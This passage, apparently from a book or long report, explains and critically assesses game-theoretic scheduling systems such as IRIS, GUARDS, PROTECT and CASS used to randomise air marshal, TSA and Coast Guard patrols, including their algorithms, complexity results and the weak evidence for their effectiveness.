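
The service evaluated IRIS internally, concluded that it met the requirements and started a pilot in October 2009. It did not tell the researchers how it had reached that conclusion. Perrault and colleagues describe the software as still in use in 2020.

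The published tests are simulations. For the week of 2,571 flights, a uniform random schedule earned the defender 81% of what IRIS's method earned. The flights were real, but the researchers made up the payoffs and the number of marshals. The real number is also secret. As with ARMOR, the method could not have scored lower than the random schedule in this comparison.

A more basic doubt is whether an attacker could know the coverage of each flight, as the model assumes. Marshals travel undercover, so a frequent passenger would learn little about how many flights carry one. Jain and colleagues reply in effect that the service worries about insiders as well as surveillance. Someone who knew which passengers were marshals could estimate the coverage over time.

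### How fast the rosters multiply

Suppose two marshals must be assigned to two different flights out of four. The six possible rosters are flights 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. In general, m marshals can guard n flights in "n choose m" ways, a number that grows very quickly when m and n rise together.

| Flights | Marshals | Possible rosters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45 |
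| 20 | 4 | 4,845 |
| 40 | 8 | about 77 million |
| 100 | 10 | about 17 trillion |

DOBSS needs a separate probability for every roster, so it runs out of memory on problems far smaller than an airline timetable. Longer trips increase the number of rosters. With 100 flights and trips of three flights each, there can be about 100,000 trips, and roughly 10⁴³ ways to assign ten marshals to them.

### Coverage instead of rosters

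Since payoffs depend only on the target struck and whether it is guarded, Kiekintveld and colleagues could avoid listing rosters. Their program, ERASER, solves directly for the coverage of each flight. Its main constraints are that each coverage lies between 0 and 1 and that the coverages add up to no more than the number of marshals. The constraints that make the attacker choose a best response are much like those in DOBSS. With 100 flights and ten marshals, the defender's strategy takes 100 numbers to describe instead of 17 trillion.

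To produce actual rosters, the service has to turn the coverages back into assignments. For example, four flights might have coverages of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to two marshals. One simple method, comb sampling, lays these numbers end to end along a line of length 2. Flight 1 occupies 0 to 0.8, flight 2 occupies 0.8 to 1.4, flight 3 occupies 1.4 to 1.8 and flight 4 occupies the rest. The computer picks a random point between 0 and 1, then sends one marshal to the flight at that point and the other to the flight at the point exactly 1 further along.

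- A point below 0.4 gives flights 1 and 2.
- A point between 0.4 and 0.8 gives flights 1 and 3.
- A point above 0.8 gives flights 2 and 4.

Using these rosters 40%, 40% and 20% of the time reproduces all four coverages with only three of the six possible rosters. But an attacker who learned from a leak that flight 4 had a marshal would know that flight 1, normally the best guarded, had none.

ERASER greatly reduced computing time. It solved random games with 3,000 targets and 25 resources in about 13 minutes, even though such a game has around 10⁶⁰ rosters. An even faster program, ORIGAMI, builds up coverage as in the three-target example above. It solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 resources in an hour and a half.

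### Where trips cause trouble

Marshals fly round trips, so how often one flight is covered affects how often others are. If one marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, covering flights 1 and 3 half the time each means covering flight 2 all the time. IRIS therefore uses an extended program, ERASER-C, which gives each trip a probability. The probability that a flight is covered is the sum of the probabilities of all the trips that include it.

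For some sets of trips, ERASER-C produces coverage that no roster can provide. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with five flights and three marshals. The possible trips are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1, and no flight may carry more than one marshal. ERASER-C can give every trip a probability of one half. This uses only two and a half marshals on average, and because each flight belongs to two trips, every flight appears to have 100% coverage.

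In reality, once two marshals have taken trips with no flight in common, only one flight is left. No third trip fits, so the third marshal stays home and one flight goes unguarded. There are five full rosters, one for each flight left out. The defender does best by choosing among them with equal probability, which covers each flight 80% of the time.

The error matters because it makes the attacker appear deterred when he is not. An attacker in this example gains 5 from an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, so deterrence requires marshals on a flight more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. According to ERASER-C's answer, the attacker would lose 1 by attacking any flight. With the coverage the marshals can actually provide, he gains 0.2 on average and has a reason to attack.

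IRIS avoids this problem because each of its trips pairs an outbound flight with a return flight. A loop of such trips must alternate between outbound and return flights, so unlike the loop of five, it always has an even number of flights. Kiekintveld and colleagues had already noted that odd loops could cause problems. Domestic marshals, however, often fly longer tours through several cities, and ERASER-C can't be relied on for those.

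### Adding rosters only when they help

Jain, Kardeş and colleagues returned to using rosters, but without listing them all. Their program, ASPEN, uses a technique called branch and price. The "price" part, also known as column generation, starts with a few rosters and finds the best probabilities for them. It then calculates how much extra coverage of each flight would be worth to the defender and searches for the roster that would add the most value. If that roster would improve the result, ASPEN adds it and repeats the calculation. Otherwise, the current mixture is the best possible.

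In the five-flight example, suppose ASPEN starts with the roster that leaves out flight 5. The attacker would strike flight 5, so the most useful addition is a roster that covers it, such as the one leaving out flight 4.

| Rosters available | Coverage of the least guarded flights |
|---|---|
| Leaves out 5 | 0% |
| Leaves out 5 or 4 | 50% |
| Leaves out 5, 4 or 3 | 67% |
| Leaves out 5, 4, 3 or 2 | 75% |
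| Leaves out any one flight | 80% |

At each step, the search looks for a roster that covers all of the currently weakest flights. After the fifth roster, all five flights are equally weak and no roster covers them all, so the search stops.

There are too many possible rosters to check each one, so ASPEN treats the search for the next roster as a problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest cost. Each marshal is a unit of goods, each trip is a path, and each flight on the path has a cost based on the value of covering it. Standard methods solve such problems quickly.

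The "branch" part deals with the attacker's choice. ASPEN treats each flight the attacker could strike as a separate case, with its own best mixture for the defender. To avoid solving every case, it first solves an easier game that relaxes the rules about trips, which gives an upper limit on how well the defender could do in each case. ASPEN then starts with the case that has the highest limit and stops once it has a solution at least as good as the limits for all the remaining cases.

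ASPEN needs every full roster in this tiny example, but very few in large games. With 200 flights, 1,000 possible trips of five flights each and ten marshals, it generated an average of 941 rosters out of as many as 10²³. To the researchers' surprise, it was also up to six times faster than ERASER-C on some of the simple two-flight problems that ERASER-C can handle.

### Why no method is fast in every case

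ASPEN can still take a very long time on some problems. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, worked out which versions of the scheduling problem can always be solved reasonably fast and which are NP-hard.

| | One flight per marshal | One flight out, one back | Any two flights | Three or more flights |
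|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals can all fly the same trips | Fast | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Marshals can fly different trips | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The proof for trips of three flights uses a well-known hard puzzle. The puzzle is to decide, given a collection of objects and a list of permitted groups of three, whether some of the groups cover every object exactly once. In the proof, each object becomes a flight and each permitted group becomes a trip, and there are just enough marshals to cover every flight if no trips overlap. The defender can guard every flight all the time only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that always solved the marshals' problem quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

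Korzhyk and his co-authors place the air marshals' problem among the harder cases, those with round trips. To show what can go wrong, they use an example with two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, C and D. One marshal can fly A–C or B–D, and the other can fly A–D or B–C. If each marshal takes each trip half the time, every flight appears to be covered 100% of the time. But whichever trips they take, the two marshals share one flight and leave another uncovered.

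This example depends on different kinds of marshals being able to board the same flights. In IRIS, marshals differ in kind by office, and a marshal from the Los Angeles office flies only trips that start in Los Angeles. If no two offices shared a departure airport, their marshals would never be eligible for the same flight, and each office's part of the roster would fall in the easier row of the table. The real problem may therefore be easier than its place in the table suggests, at least for simple round trips.

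In *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018) put the limit of the best exact solver at about 200 flights, while some 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. IRIS could handle thousands of flights because it computed coverages and then used quick methods to find rosters that came close to them. Sinha and colleagues proposed a faster method that accepts a slightly worse schedule. It first solves for the coverages as if all of them were achievable, then uses weighted random draws to produce rosters and repairs any that break the rules. On air marshal problems, the method handled 3,500 flights and reduced the defender's payoff by less than 5%. It was up to 1,000 times faster than exact methods.

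That 5% comes from experiments and isn't guaranteed for every timetable. The same paper proves that even getting reasonably close to the best schedule is NP-hard in the worst case. The method also works only for zero-sum games, so the service would have to give up separate estimates of what attackers want.

An agency might not accept such a trade-off. The developers of GUARDS report that the TSA wanted provably optimal schedules, and that a guarantee of being close to optimal might not have been enough to justify a schedule. This standard seems too strict, since a schedule is optimal only for the payoffs that experts have estimated, and those estimates could easily be wrong by more than 5%.

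### GUARDS and attackers who get round a measure

Each IRIS marshal does the same job, but TSA staff at an airport have many possible tasks, such as screening passengers, cargo or employees and patrolling the perimeter, and they can't do them all at once. Pita, Tambe and colleagues say in *GUARDS* (2011) that the possible combinations of these activities at one airport can exceed 10 trillion. Attackers might use a gun, a suitcase bomb or a chemical weapon, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another.

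GUARDS describes an attack by where it takes place and which security measures it is designed to get round, because listing every weapon and plan for every airport would have been impractical. For example, if the TSA always screens passengers but never luggage, the attacker can put a bomb in a suitcase. Each measure the attack gets round lowers the attacker's payoff, to reflect the extra time, money or difficulty.

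Pita and colleagues illustrate this with two areas of an airport, two possible security measures in each and enough staff to run two of the four. Suppose the TSA runs one measure in each area and uses the same two every day. An attacker who has noticed this can strike area 2 with a plan that avoids the measure in use there, for a payoff of 7 to the attacker and −17 to the TSA.

The TSA does better by choosing at random which measure to run in each area. The measures within an area are equally good in this example, so each should run equally often. This also makes the game smaller, because the program computes only how many staff to send to each area. The table lists the TSA's payoff first, then the attacker's.

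| Staff | Area 1, getting round nothing | Area 1, getting round one measure | Area 2, getting round nothing | Area 2, getting round one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in area 1 | 2, −1 | 4, −3 | −20, 10 | −17, 7 |
| One in each | 2, −1 | −2, 0 | 5, −5 | −4.5, −0.5 |
| Both in area 2 | −10, 5 | −8, 3 | 5, −5 | 8, −8 |

(The published table has −5 instead of −0.5 for the attacker in the middle row. This looks like a misprint, since the attacker gets 7 half the time and −8 the other half.)

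If the TSA puts one member of staff in each area every day, the attacker's best plan is to strike area 1 and try to get round one measure. The attacker then breaks even and the TSA gets −2. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium also varies the split between areas, with one person in each area on 67% of days, both in area 1 on 19% and both in area 2 on 14%. The TSA's expected payoff rises to 0.29 and the attacker's falls to −0.14.

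This result again depends on how the attacker breaks ties. Three of the four plans give the attacker a payoff of −0.14, and in the equilibrium the attacker picks the one that is best for the TSA. If the attacker instead chose to evade one measure in area 2, the TSA would get −5.10. The tie is harmless only if the attacker can also choose not to attack, since that would be better for the attacker than any of the plans.

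In simulations with ten areas and three security measures in each, Pita and colleagues compared GUARDS with a uniform schedule and with a simpler version of the game in which attackers could not get round particular measures. Only GUARDS gave the defender a positive average payoff. But they scored all three on the assumption that attackers can get round measures, which is what GUARDS had optimized for. The test shows how much a defender could lose by ignoring this ability if attackers have it.

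### One formula for 400 airports

The researchers had worked directly with the police in Los Angeles to build ARMOR, but they could not do that at 400 airports. TSA headquarters could not write one schedule for all of them because each airport has its own layout and risks. The TSA also did not want every airport to set its own standards.

The researchers and the TSA divided the work between headquarters and the airports. Headquarters defined the types of area, the standard security measures and what staff could do. Each airport then entered its own areas, any unusual measures and the number of staff available each day. Airports also answered set questions about each area, such as how many people an attack might kill and whether access was restricted. A formula based on the TSA's risk assessment method converted the answers into numerical payoffs.

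Asking security staff for payoffs directly would probably have worked badly. Pita and colleagues warn that staff using a ten-point scale may rate every successful attack −10 for themselves and 10 for the attacker. The program would then have no basis for protecting one area more than another. Factual questions make such answers less likely and keep airports comparable, although a mistake in the shared formula would affect every airport that used it.

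An early version of the program cut off the decimals when it showed the percentage of staff assigned to each area, so the percentages added up to less than 100. Users concluded that the program was leaving some staff idle.

GUARDS did not reach all 400 airports in the period these papers cover. In December 2009, *Security Applications* (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues) reported tests of an early version at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles. The 2011 paper describes an evaluation at one undisclosed airport; national use was to follow if it succeeded. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) still describes GUARDS as under evaluation.

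GUARDS solves a separate game for each airport and treats the number of staff there as fixed. Even a full rollout would therefore not have allowed it to move staff between airports or account for an attacker who compares several airports and picks the weakest.

### Screening passengers by risk

Researchers designed a later game for the TSA's DARMS programme (Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution), which aimed to match the screening of passengers to their risk. In the game, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, the TSA sorts passengers into categories by risk level and flight, and each category goes through some mix of screening teams, such as an X-ray machine combined with a metal detector. The TSA must screen every passenger, and each machine can handle only so many people an hour. The attacker can choose a flight but not a risk level. If a category has ten passengers, and four go through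 a team that catches 90% of attackers while six go through one that catches 50%, an attacker in that category has a 66% chance of being caught. In simulations, the best exact method could handle 110 flights an hour, half as many as can leave Atlanta, while a faster approximate method managed 280 with a loss of less than 1.5%.

### Are the marshals worth the money?

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, estimated in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008) that air marshals cost about $180 million per life saved, compared with $800,000 for strengthened cockpit doors. US regulators typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Even a schedule that doubled the marshals' effect would only lower their cost to about $90 million per life saved. These figures depend on judgments about how much each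 measure reduces the risk of a hijacking, which nobody can measure directly.

In its 2016 report GAO-16-582, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Air Marshal Service did not consider risk when dividing its marshals between domestic and international flights. The service based the split on its travel budget and the number of marshals instead. IRIS could not correct this, because it takes the number of marshals available for international flights as given and finds the best use for them.

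In GAO-17-794 (2017), the GAO examined the costs and effectiveness of aviation security as a whole and found that the TSA had no measure of how well air marshals deter attacks and did not systematically compare the value of its different security measures. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, agreed with the recommendations in both reports. Kiekintveld and colleagues had called even the possibility of a marshal on board "a powerful deterrent", but offered no measurement to support this.

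## Coast Guard patrols in Boston and other ports

The assumption that attackers study patrols before choosing a target fits ports better than aircraft, because anyone on a waterfront can see a Coast Guard boat, while air marshals travel undercover. In April 2011 the Coast Guard began scheduling its Boston patrols with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), another program from Tambe's group. New York followed in early 2012, and Los Angeles and Long Beach on 1 February 2013, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013).

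ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS assume that the attacker always picks the best target. PROTECT instead assumes that attackers make mistakes, and An and colleagues believe it was the first deployed security system to do so.

### Patrol areas and routes

The Coast Guard considered every US port for the trial. It chose Boston for its simple, confined geography and its mix of infrastructure, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*.

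The researchers first tried letting a boat go from any target to almost any other. This would have required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the Coast Guard thought it micromanaged the crews. It also ignored that a crew can often watch several targets from one spot. The researchers therefore grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas.

Each patrol starts and ends at the base, moves between neighbouring areas and fits within a time limit. In every area the crew does one of three activities, which Defense Media Network lists as query, observe and transit. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attacker, but they leave time for fewer areas. One sample patrol left the base in area 1 at 3 p.m., went through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and came back the same way. The computer picks the starting hour separately, with every hour equally likely.

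A contracted risk analysis company set the payoffs for each target based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. PROTECT combines these with the effectiveness of each patrol activity, which depends on how long the activity takes. In *PROTECT*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) give an example in which the defender gains 150 by stopping an attack and loses 50 by failing to. If a brief visit stops half of all attacks, a route that includes one is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50 to the defender when the attacker strikes that target. A visit that stops three-quarters of attacks is worth 100. Coverage in PROTECT is therefore the probability that a patrol would stop the attack, which is lower than the probability that a boat visits.

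The team modeled the Boston patrols as a zero-sum game, so the analysts did not have to estimate separately what attackers want. An and colleagues describe this assumption as a first step, which the Coast Guard proposed to relax later.

### Merging and removing routes

The number of possible routes grows very quickly as the time limit increases, but many of them protect the port equally well. In an example from Shieh and colleagues, area 1 is the base and contains targets 1 and 2, while areas 2 and 3 contain targets 3 and 4. A crew can make a brief or a thorough visit to each area. The table shows the defender's payoff for an attack on each target.

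| What the patrol does | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief visits to areas 1 and 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| Thorough visit to area 1, brief visit to area 2 | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| Brief visits to all three areas | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Three routes fit the second row, because the crew passes through area 1 twice and can be thorough on the way out, on the way back or both times. PROTECT merges them into one entry by counting only the most effective activity in each area, since a second visit within a short patrol is assumed to add little.

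PROTECT then removes the first row, since the second is at least as good at every target and better at two. It keeps the second and third rows because each is better than the other at some target. For 90-minute patrols in Boston, merging and removing routes cut memory use from 540 megabytes to 20 and computing time from 30 seconds to 11. Without these steps, the program could not handle longer patrols.

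After PROTECT finds the best probabilities, it expands each merged entry into its full routes and chooses among them with equal probability. This makes the boat harder to predict without changing the coverage of any target.

### Quantal response

In the quantal response model, an attacker chooses better targets more often but not always the best one. If Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, the chance of an attack on it is

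exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ).

The sum includes all the targets, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the attacker favors better targets. At λ = 0 the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ approaches infinity the probability of choosing the best target approaches 1.

In the three-target example from the start, the attacker's expected payoffs under the equilibrium schedule are 3.75, 3.75 and 2. At λ = 0.5, the attacker strikes the third target about 17% of the time. This falls to 3.5% at λ = 1.5 and to less than 0.05% at λ = 4. The remaining attacks are split equally between the first two targets.

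The meaning of a λ value depends on the payoff scale. If the analysts had scored the same targets from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, a λ of 0.15 would describe the same behaviour as 1.5 does now.

Oddly, the model also implies that more protection can hurt the defender. If someone else guarded the third target permanently and for free, the defender's expected loss against an attacker with λ = 1.5 would rise from 3.69 to 3.74, because attacks that would have gone to that minor target would go to the major ones instead. Removing routes that look inferior, as PROTECT does, can therefore leave the defender worse off when attackers make mistakes.

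### How the team chose λ = 1.5

Nobody had attack data from which to estimate λ. The Coast Guard's experts on terrorist behaviour ruled out an attacker who chooses targets at random and one who never makes a mistake, and they suggested allowing for a broad range in between. The researchers then tried different values of λ with Boston's payoffs. The predicted attacks were spread almost evenly over the targets at λ = 0.5 and fell almost entirely on one target at λ = 4, so the researchers used these values as the ends of the range.

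To pick a value of λ from this range, they computed the best schedule for each of several assumed values and scored each schedule against attackers whose real λ was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 4. The schedule that assumed 1.5 had the highest average score.

This procedure is sensible if all those values are equally likely, but the evidence doesn't show that they are. Averaging also gives no special weight to the most capable attackers, whom the Coast Guard presumably fears most. Shieh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing λ "remains a complex issue".

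### How PASAQ finds the schedule

Quantal response makes the best schedule harder to compute because the defender's expected payoff becomes a fraction. The denominator is the sum of the attacker's weights, exp(λUᵢ), over all targets. The numerator is the same sum with each weight multiplied by the defender's expected payoff at that target. This fraction can have several peaks as the coverages vary, so a method that just keeps improving a schedule may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

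PROTECT uses an algorithm called PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of the optimal Strategy Against Quantal response), which has two parts.

1. The first part is a binary search. PASAQ takes a value r halfway between a payoff that the defender can certainly achieve and one that the defender cannot exceed. It then asks whether any schedule makes N/D at least r. Since D is always positive, this is the same as asking whether any schedule makes rD − N zero or less, which gets rid of the fraction. If the answer is yes, r becomes the new lower limit, and otherwise it becomes the new upper limit. Each round halves the gap, so eleven rounds shrink a gap of 15 to less than 0.01.

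2. The second part answers the question in each round. The expression rD − N still contains two curves for every target, exp(−βx) and x·exp(−βx). Here x is the target's coverage, and β is λ times the difference between the attacker's payoffs for success and failure. PASAQ divides the range of x from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and replaces each curve with straight lines between the dividing points. A set of yes-or-no variables makes the pieces fill up in order. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of problem that DOBSS solves.

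An and colleagues bound how far PASAQ's answer can fall short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks towards zero as K grows and the gap in the binary search narrows, so PASAQ can in principle get arbitrarily close to the best answer. However, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with β. For a target worth 10 to a successful attacker and −5 to one who fails, that factor is about six billion at λ = 1.5. The bound is therefore of little use for any practical number of pieces, although the real error is probably far smaller.

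### Testing the model on people

The researchers based their case for quantal response on an online game much like the pirates-and-treasure game that Pita and colleagues had used to test ARMOR's method. Every player knew the payoffs and the exact probability of a guard at each gate. Players earned about $14.10 on average.

The experiment used seven payoff tables, three of them from the earlier pirate experiments. For each table, five algorithms produced a schedule, and 40 people attacked each schedule:

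- DOBSS assumes a perfect attacker.
- COBRA allows for choices within a set margin of the best.
- BRQR assumes quantal response and uses PASAQ.
- BRPT uses prospect theory, a psychological model in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.
- RPT is a version of BRPT that also allows for imprecise choices.

BRQR scored higher than DOBSS and COBRA on all seven tables. The difference was statistically significant on five tables against DOBSS and on three against COBRA. RPT came closest, matching BRQR on four tables and scoring clearly lower on the other three. BRPT, which models human psychology but not imprecision, scored lower than BRQR on all seven. This suggests that allowing for mistakes matters more than describing exactly how people think about risk.

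The results are good evidence that quantal response describes ordinary players better than perfect rationality does, but weaker evidence for using it in Boston. The assumption about ties that made DOBSS perform worse in the pirate game is harmless in a zero-sum game like the one PROTECT solves. The comparison also left out the cautious maximin schedule, which DOBSS produces in such a game and which quantal response must outperform in Boston.

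### Perfect attackers and imperfect patrols

An and colleagues made this comparison by simulation, using Boston's payoffs and attackers with λ from 0 to 6. The schedule tuned to λ = 1.5 earned the defender more than DOBSS's schedule for every λ from 0.5 to 4. A uniform random schedule did well against an attacker who chose at random (λ = 0), but quickly fell behind as λ rose.

If crews carry out both schedules exactly, the tuned schedule cannot keep its lead as attackers get closer to perfect. DOBSS's zero-sum schedule already makes the attacker's best target worth as little as possible, so the tuned schedule can at best match it against a perfect attacker.

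The three-target example shows what the defender gains and loses by tuning. Each entry in the last three columns is the defender's expected loss.

| Schedule | Coverage of the three targets | Attacker with λ = 0.5 | Attacker with λ = 1.5 | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum equilibrium | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.45 | 3.69 | 3.75 |
| Tuned to λ = 1.5 | 0.636, 0.364, 0 | 3.43 | 3.68 | 3.82 |
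| Tuned to λ = 0.5 | 0.659, 0.341, 0 | 3.42 | 3.72 | 3.95 |

Tuning shifts coverage towards the most valuable target, because an error-prone attacker will not fully exploit the weaker coverage of the second. Tuning to λ = 1.5 improves the defender's result by only 0.01 if the attacker's λ is 1.5, and worsens it by 0.07 if the attacker makes no errors. Tuning to 0.5 gives a worse result than not tuning, even against an attacker with λ = 1.5. The gains may be larger in a real port with many more targets, but a wrong guess about the attacker carries the same kind of risk there.

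Boat crews have other duties and may miss part of a patrol. An and colleagues simulated this by randomly raising or lowering each target's coverage by up to 0.1 or 0.2. With these errors, the tuned schedule beat DOBSS's at every value of λ they tested. DOBSS makes several targets equally attractive, so random errors are likely to leave at least one of them weaker than planned. The tuned schedule usually has a single weakest target, so errors elsewhere matter less.

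The small example behaves the same way. Suppose the coverage of each of the first two targets is 0.1 higher or lower than planned, and an attacker who makes no mistakes sees the actual coverage. The expected loss under the zero-sum schedule rises from 3.75 to 4.25, while the schedule tuned to λ = 1.5 loses slightly less, 4.23. But a defender who plans for such errors can cut the loss to 4.20 with coverages of 0.65 and 0.35, without assuming that the attacker makes mistakes. The simulations are therefore a better argument for including missed patrols in the model than for quantal response.

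Shieh and colleagues also tested errors on the attacker's side. When attackers misjudged the coverage, the tuned schedule did even better than before. When the researchers randomly altered the attackers' payoffs, both schedules did better, because attackers no longer always chose what hurt the defender most. These tests did not change the defender's payoffs. If the risk analysts had underestimated the damage from losing a particular pier, neither schedule would have protected it enough.

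### Boston before and after

The trial in Boston began with a 60-day schedule, and one user soon suspected a fault because no patrol started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. With 60 patrols and 24 equally likely starting hours, each hour has an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two missing hours is normal. Another user thought the schedule was not random because it kept returning to one area, but that area was worth about ten times as much as the areas the boats rarely visited. The researchers therefore wrote a briefing on probability for the Coast Guard.

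An and colleagues published graphs of how often boats visited each area on each day of the week, before and after PROTECT. Before PROTECT, there were many patrols on the fifth day and few on the second. The more valuable areas got more visits than the less valuable ones on some days and fewer on others. Afterwards, the dip on the second day was gone, and the more valuable areas got more visits than the less valuable ones fairly consistently through the week.

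These graphs are better evidence than anything the airport police published about ARMOR, because they show what the boats did. PROTECT removed the quiet second day, which an attacker could have exploited. But the researchers hid the number of visits for security reasons, and the Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas during the same period, so outsiders can't compare a particular target's coverage before and after PROTECT. The regular pattern in the second graph mostly shows that crews followed the schedule, and it doesn't show that PROTECT's probabilities were better than those of a simpler random schedule that favoured valuable areas.

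Defense Media Network reports that the station exceeded the Coast Guard's required number of visits without adding crews or boat hours, and returned more often to the infrastructure at greatest risk. Having the schedule 60 days ahead also made it easier to plan crew rest, training and boat maintenance. But one leaked document could reveal two months of patrols. The Coast Guard runs PROTECT on computers that are not connected to any network, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

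A Coast Guard team of mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, also assessed the port before and after the changes. Its job was to look at targets as someone with ties to al-Qaeda might. It found that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues give no scores and do not explain how the team measured deterrence. The team was also partly judging its own work, because its advice had helped persuade the researchers to drop the assumption of a perfect attacker and it had given the boat crews new guidance on how to conduct patrols.

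That guidance is the main obstacle to crediting PROTECT with the changes that followed. Before PROTECT, there were no documented reports of illicit activity in the port. Afterwards, crews reported some, and businesses around the harbour remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. An and colleagues attribute this to PROTECT and the guidance together. They point out that the number of boats had not increased, which rules out added resources, the explanation that weakens the evidence on gun seizures at Los Angeles airport.

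Several other explanations remain. Crews who have just learned what to look for will notice more, whatever route they take. The project had also led the Coast Guard to rethink what crews should do at each stop and to write new tactics and procedures. Rear Admiral Daniel Neptun, who commanded the district that includes Boston and New York, told Defense Media Network that the crews were "invigorated" and took pride in the new patrols. Such enthusiasm could temporarily raise the number of reports under almost any new system.

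The size of the change is unknown too, since neither paper gives the number of reports, their subject or the period over which the Coast Guard counted them. The lack of recorded reports before PROTECT may reflect poor record-keeping as much as a lack of crime.

The Coast Guard had a good opportunity to separate these causes because it introduced PROTECT in Boston, New York and Los Angeles about a year apart. It could have given all three ports the new guidance at once, then compared the ports that had the software with those still waiting for it. The published accounts show no sign that it did.

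### Protecting ferries on the move

In PROTECT's model, attackers choose a target but not a time. A real attacker who watches the patrol boat return to base might strike while it is there. Time matters even more when the target moves, as a ferry does. The Staten Island Ferry carries 21 million people a year, with up to 4,500 on its largest boats (Johnson 2013, *How The US Coast Guard Uses Game Theory To Protect New York*).

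Fang, Jiang and Tambe (2013), in *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources*, built a model in which the attacker chooses both a ferry and a moment to strike it. A patrol boat protects every ferry within a certain distance. If a successful attack on a ferry at time t is worth U(t), one boat is close enough with probability ω(t), and a boat that is close enough stops the attack with probability C, the attacker expects

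(1 − C·ω(t)) U(t).

The value U(t) changes during the crossing, for example because a ferry may be easier to hit while stopped at a terminal. The game is zero-sum, so the defender looks for the patrol that minimizes the attacker's payoff from the best choice of ferry and time.

There are again too many routes to list. With 11 positions along the crossing and 16 points in time, a boat fast enough to reach any position at each step would have about 46 quadrillion routes. The program, called CASS, instead uses fewer than 2,000 numbers, each giving the probability that the boat moves from one position to another during a particular time step.

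CASS restricts the patrol boats to these positions and times but lets the attacker strike at any moment. A simpler version, DASS, considers only attacks at the fixed times, so it can leave the ferries poorly protected between them. In a test with three ferries and two patrol boats, DASS limited the attacker's expected payoff to 3.50 at the times it considered, which were two minutes apart, but an attack shortly after the fourth minute had an expected payoff of 4.99. CASS reduced the attacker's highest expected payoff at any moment to 3.82.

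CASS needs to check only a finite number of attack times. A ferry's coverage changes only when one of the patrol boat's possible routes enters or leaves the protective distance around the ferry. Between those times, coverage is constant and the value of an attack changes linearly, so the attacker's best time is always at the start or end of the interval.

The researchers had observed boats picking one ferry and escorting it for the whole crossing. If two boats choose one of three ferries at random and protect it completely, an attack worth 10 at a terminal still has an expected value of 6.67. Under CASS, boats can leave one ferry partway and join another. The researchers extended the method from a single line to open water, where one boat might accompany a ferry out of Seattle and then turn back with a different one. Like the airport programs, CASS was bound to do well in simulations, because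 they scored it by the quantity it minimizes. Fang and colleagues report no results from actual patrols.

Their model assumes a single attacker who chooses a ferry and a time in advance and does not react to where the patrol boat is. They argue that changing plans on the spot would be difficult and risky. This seems doubtful for someone waiting in a small boat near the ferry's route, who can see whether an escort is alongside. In the three-target example, that kind of knowledge doubled the attacker's expected gain.

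One of the researchers' methods for choosing patrol routes helps a little. It selects each leg only when the boat reaches the start of that leg, so the boat's current position reveals less about where it will be in ten minutes. The method cannot protect a ferry whose escort has visibly left. An and colleagues likewise list live surveillance and coordinated attacks as problems for later versions of PROTECT.

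### PROTECT since 2013

The Coast Guard began using CASS in April 2013, according to Fang and colleagues. It also hoped to extend PROTECT to the rest of the country's 361 ports. That same month, the project won a prize for operations research, and CREATE's *ARMOR-PROTECT Project Wins Wagner Prize* reported that the Coast Guard's research centre was working to deploy the system nationwide. (CREATE is the research centre at the University of Southern California that funded the work.)

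A U.S. Coast Guard web page still online in June 2026 stated that Boston "continues using PROTECT" and that New York and Los Angeles/Long Beach were testing it before a release across the service. But the Coast Guard had published the same text by October 2012, so the page is not evidence of what has happened since. No later Coast Guard or GAO document appears to establish whether the national release took place or whether any port still uses the software. The Coast Guard may have dropped PROTECT, or it may have kept using it without disclosing this to potential attackers.

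## Field experiments on the Los Angeles Metro

Attacks on airports and ports are too rare for anyone to judge a patrol schedule by counting them, but people ride trains without a ticket every day. In the early 2010s the Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 rail passengers a day, and at most stations nothing physically stopped them from boarding without paying. Consultants estimated in 2007 that 6% had no ticket, which would be 18,000 people a day. Officers can count the ones they catch, so a few weeks of patrols yield enough data to compare two schedules. Trying out a weaker schedule also costs only some unpaid fares. (Poachers, whom the same researchers turned to later, leave countable evidence too.)

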